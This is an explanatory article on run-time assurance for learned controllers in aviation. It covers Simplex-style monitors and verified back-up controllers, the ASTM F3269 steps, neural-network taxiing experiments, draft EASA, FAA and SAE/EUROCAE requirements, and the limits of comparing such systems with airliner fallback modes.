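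Stopping is the simplest reaction for a vehicle on the ground, but the chance to stop can pass quickly. On the Malaysia Airlines take-off, it passed within 27 seconds. An aircraft that does stop on a runway is safe only until another one needs to land there. An airliner in flight has no equivalent to stopping. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) describes the standard response for a single drone as ending the flight or loitering, but a loitering drone eventually runs out of energy.

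### How does run-time assurance work?

Run-time assurance combines these reactions in one design. Engineers let a complex controller run without proving that it always behaves well, and a monitor switches to a verified back-up when a safety condition is threatened. Testing alone is impractical for many such controllers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), which analyses a neural network for flying an aircraft in formation, says that assuring an autonomous controller by testing could take hundreds of billions of hours.

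The classic version is the Simplex architecture. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it runs a high-performance controller, which can include a neural network, in parallel with a carefully developed one that engineers can verify. The engineers define the vehicle's safe states, then a smaller set of states from which the verified controller can always recover. The system switches to that controller at the edge of the smaller set, while recovery is still possible. The paper cites the Boeing 777 as an example, with a complex main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

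The switching condition has to allow for delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a neural network steers an aircraft along a runway at speed v = 10 metres per second. The aircraft must stay within 15 metres of the centreline, and the back-up applies the brakes, slowing the aircraft at a = 2 metres per second squared. If the aircraft points up to θ = 10 degrees off course and the monitor and switch take t = 0.5 seconds, the latest safe distance from the centreline at which to trigger the switch is

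15 − (v × t + v² / 2a) × sin θ = 15 − (5 + 25) × 0.174 ≈ 9.8 metres.

Waiting for 35 flags in a row from a camera running at ten frames a second would add a 3.5-second delay and reduce the threshold to 3.7 metres. False flags would then trigger the switch less often, but ordinary wandering would trigger it more often.

#### The current standard

The standards organisation ASTM first published its run-time assurance standard, F3269, in 2017. The current version, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It divides the work into steps:

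1. **Check the inputs.** An input manager removes invalid data and compares the rest with other measurements, past values and known models of behaviour.
2. **Monitor.** A safety monitor watches the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
3. **Switch.** If either crosses a trigger threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function. The threshold lies inside the outer safety limits, and the system has failed if it crosses those.
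4. **Recover.** The recovery function keeps the aircraft within the outer limits. It must be ready at the moment of selection and may use only data that have passed the input checks.
5. **Return.** The monitor may give control back once the complex function behaves acceptably again. Designers should prevent rapid switching back and forth.

The arrangement protects the aircraft only in conditions where both a monitor and a recovery function work. If the monitor is reliable up to 15 metres per second but the back-up can stop the aircraft safely only from 10, the limit is 10. ASTM writes this as the overlap of two sets of conditions, D_M for the monitors and D_RF for the recovery functions:

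D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M.

The airliner cases show why the first and last steps need care. ASTM's examples of input checks include a range check and a parity check, but the false angle of attack on Qantas 72 would have passed both. On Air France 447, the flight director's crossbars kept reappearing with orders that nobody had selected, which shows the danger of letting a system return too easily.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes filters that correct the complex controller's command gradually instead of switching abruptly. In another approach, the system keeps calculating a safe path from its present state and can follow the latest one at any time. This helps when the input itself fails, because the system can prepare the path while the data are still good.

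### What have the taxiing experiments shown?

Boeing's experimental taxiing system has become a common test case. A camera sends images to a neural network, which estimates how many metres the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees it is off course. A conventional controller uses those two estimates to steer. TaxiNet, the network in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), has 24 layers. A similar system in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. It reduces the 216,000 numbers in each image (360 by 200 pixels in three colours) to two estimates.

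Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested Boeing's system in the X-Plane flight simulator. They described a range of runway scenarios in a purpose-built programming language and used software to search them for cases where the aircraft failed to track the centreline. They then analysed the failures and retrained the network based on their findings, which removed several kinds of failure and improved the steering overall.

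The experiment tested the whole loop, including the controller and the moving aircraft, which matters because each steering error changes the next image. But retraining can fix only the failures that a search has found, and the search covered only conditions that the simulator could produce. Run-time assurance is meant to cover the rest. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) acknowledges that the learned component "may still contain surprises" and describes an architecture to keep them from affecting safety.

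That works only if the monitor has its own source of information. Suppose the network's position estimate is always 2 metres too far to the left. The controller steers until the reported error is zero, which leaves the aircraft 2 metres to the right of the centreline. A monitor that uses the network's output will find nothing wrong. A monitor with an accurate satellite position could detect the offset.

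Run-time assurance has also been tested in flight. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a 2022 flight test, by Cofer, Sattigeri and colleagues, of a collision-avoidance neural network that used it. AI-based taxiing was still being researched in August 2025, when an agenda from EASA (2025) included a joint session with Boeing on an investigation of such a system.

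### What do aviation authorities ask of learned components?

The most detailed European requirements are still drafts. EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07 in November 2025, and published a draft third issue of its guidance paper on 3 June 2026. The draft guidance also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent, according to a notice from EASA (2026). EASA took comments until 12 August.

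In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) set out what it expects in practice:

- **Monitoring.** Developers should explain how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after the system enters service.
- **Fallback.** Evidence should cover abnormal conditions and rare cases as well as normal ones, and developers should link it to the safety assessment.
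- **Human takeover.** The person needs a workable role, with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover. EASA says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal operations.

Boeing's assumption about MCAS failed on that last question. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, add that certification guidance calls for monitoring the environment during operation and checking that it matches the training data. Some of these checks can be simple. For example, if engineers approved a camera system only for use between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., a clock can enforce part of the limit.

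A joint standards group of SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry bodies, is writing a more technical standard. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standard had reached its seventh draft in August 2025, and the group aimed to publish it in June 2026. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes functions whose failure could be classed as worse than "major".

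This restriction is sensible, but it depends on classifying the failure correctly. Boeing classed a false MCAS activation in normal flight as major, so a learned version of MCAS could have qualified under that assessment. The draft also leaves out human factors. EUROCAE lists a separate report on human factors as a draft due at the end of 2026, and another on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, as due in mid-2027.

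In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) applies existing aircraft rules to learned components, with any extra evidence agreed project by project. It starts with less critical functions and treats systems that keep learning in service as a research problem. The FAA planned to publish position papers on particular uses in early 2026, but estimated that shared methods for highly critical learned systems might take three to five years.

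The roadmap also lists run-time assurance as a research topic, and in it the FAA asks why a back-up that can guarantee safe behaviour isn't the main system. Often it's because the back-up does less. For example, a back-up that applies the brakes is safe on an empty runway, but it cannot take the aircraft to the gate. If the back-up does the job almost as well as the learned system, it is hard to justify using the learned system as the main one.

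*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, assessed run-time assurance among other methods. It concluded that safety-critical uses still need significant advances in assurance and certification, including new standards specific to AI.

### Where does the comparison with airliners fail?

#### The back-up may need the same data

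An A330 reverts to alternate law because its computers have rejected the data, not because the normal control law is suspect. Simplex was designed for the opposite case, in which the data are good but the controller is unproven. If a camera image is misleading, a simpler controller that uses the same image may fail along with the neural network.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that, for certification, any data-preparation software shared by the learned function and its monitor needs the same level of assurance as the monitor. With a camera, engineers may therefore have to verify much of what they had hoped to leave unverified.

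The best response is to switch to a back-up that needs less information. Alternate 2B law does not need the true airspeed, and a taxiing aircraft can brake without the exact position of the centreline. It could also follow a stopping path calculated before the image went bad. Both options work only for a short time, and only if the monitor detects the fault promptly. A system that has to keep moving through traffic needs a second kind of sensor.

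#### There may be no trained pilot

Airline pilots train regularly for failures and work in pairs. A learned system's supervisor may have no such training or may be watching several systems at once, and there may be no supervisor at all. Even trained crews often struggled, so the airliner record gives little support for using an untrained person as the back-up.

But the recovery function doesn't have to be a person. In ASTM's main example, a system that the US Air Force uses on its F-16s, the pilot is the unverified function and an autopilot is the recovery function. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the autopilot takes over, performs a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control. This works because the danger is easy to define and the right response is nearly always to pull away from the ground. An automatic recovery is much harder to build when the safe action depends on understanding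 the scene.

#### Fallback modes are rarely used

When a fallback is rarely used, people get little practice with it and flaws in its software can stay hidden. The Air France 447 co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, and the flaw behind Qantas 72 was in a rule that mattered only after a reading had gone wrong. A fallback can also break without anyone noticing. If that happens on average once in 100,000 hours and engineers test the fallback every 10,000 hours, it will be broken about one time in 20 when the system switches to it. Testing every 100 hours reduces that to one in 2,000.

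Regular tests find broken parts but not design flaws. To find design flaws, engineers have to introduce faults deliberately, especially as the system enters and leaves the fallback, and a simple fallback makes this feasible.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that frequent real activations of a safety filter can also show that margins are shrinking, even if no single event counts as a failure. Before the accident, Air France had a similar signal in its pilots' reports of lost airspeed readings, but it judged those events by how the flights ended.

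#### A learned system may switch too often

An airliner seldom reverts to a simpler control law, so a slightly risky fallback may be acceptable. But an image detector could raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. If each one triggered a switch to the fallback, and each switch had a one in 100,000 chance of causing an accident, false alarms alone would cause an accident about every 56 hours.

ASTM therefore tells designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate in the specification. Designers can also match the reaction to the strength of the evidence, for example by holding the last value after one bad frame, slowing down after several and stopping only if the problem continues. Slowing down gives the monitor more time to check and shortens the stopping distance. An airliner in cruise can't slow down as freely, because that brings it closer to a stall.
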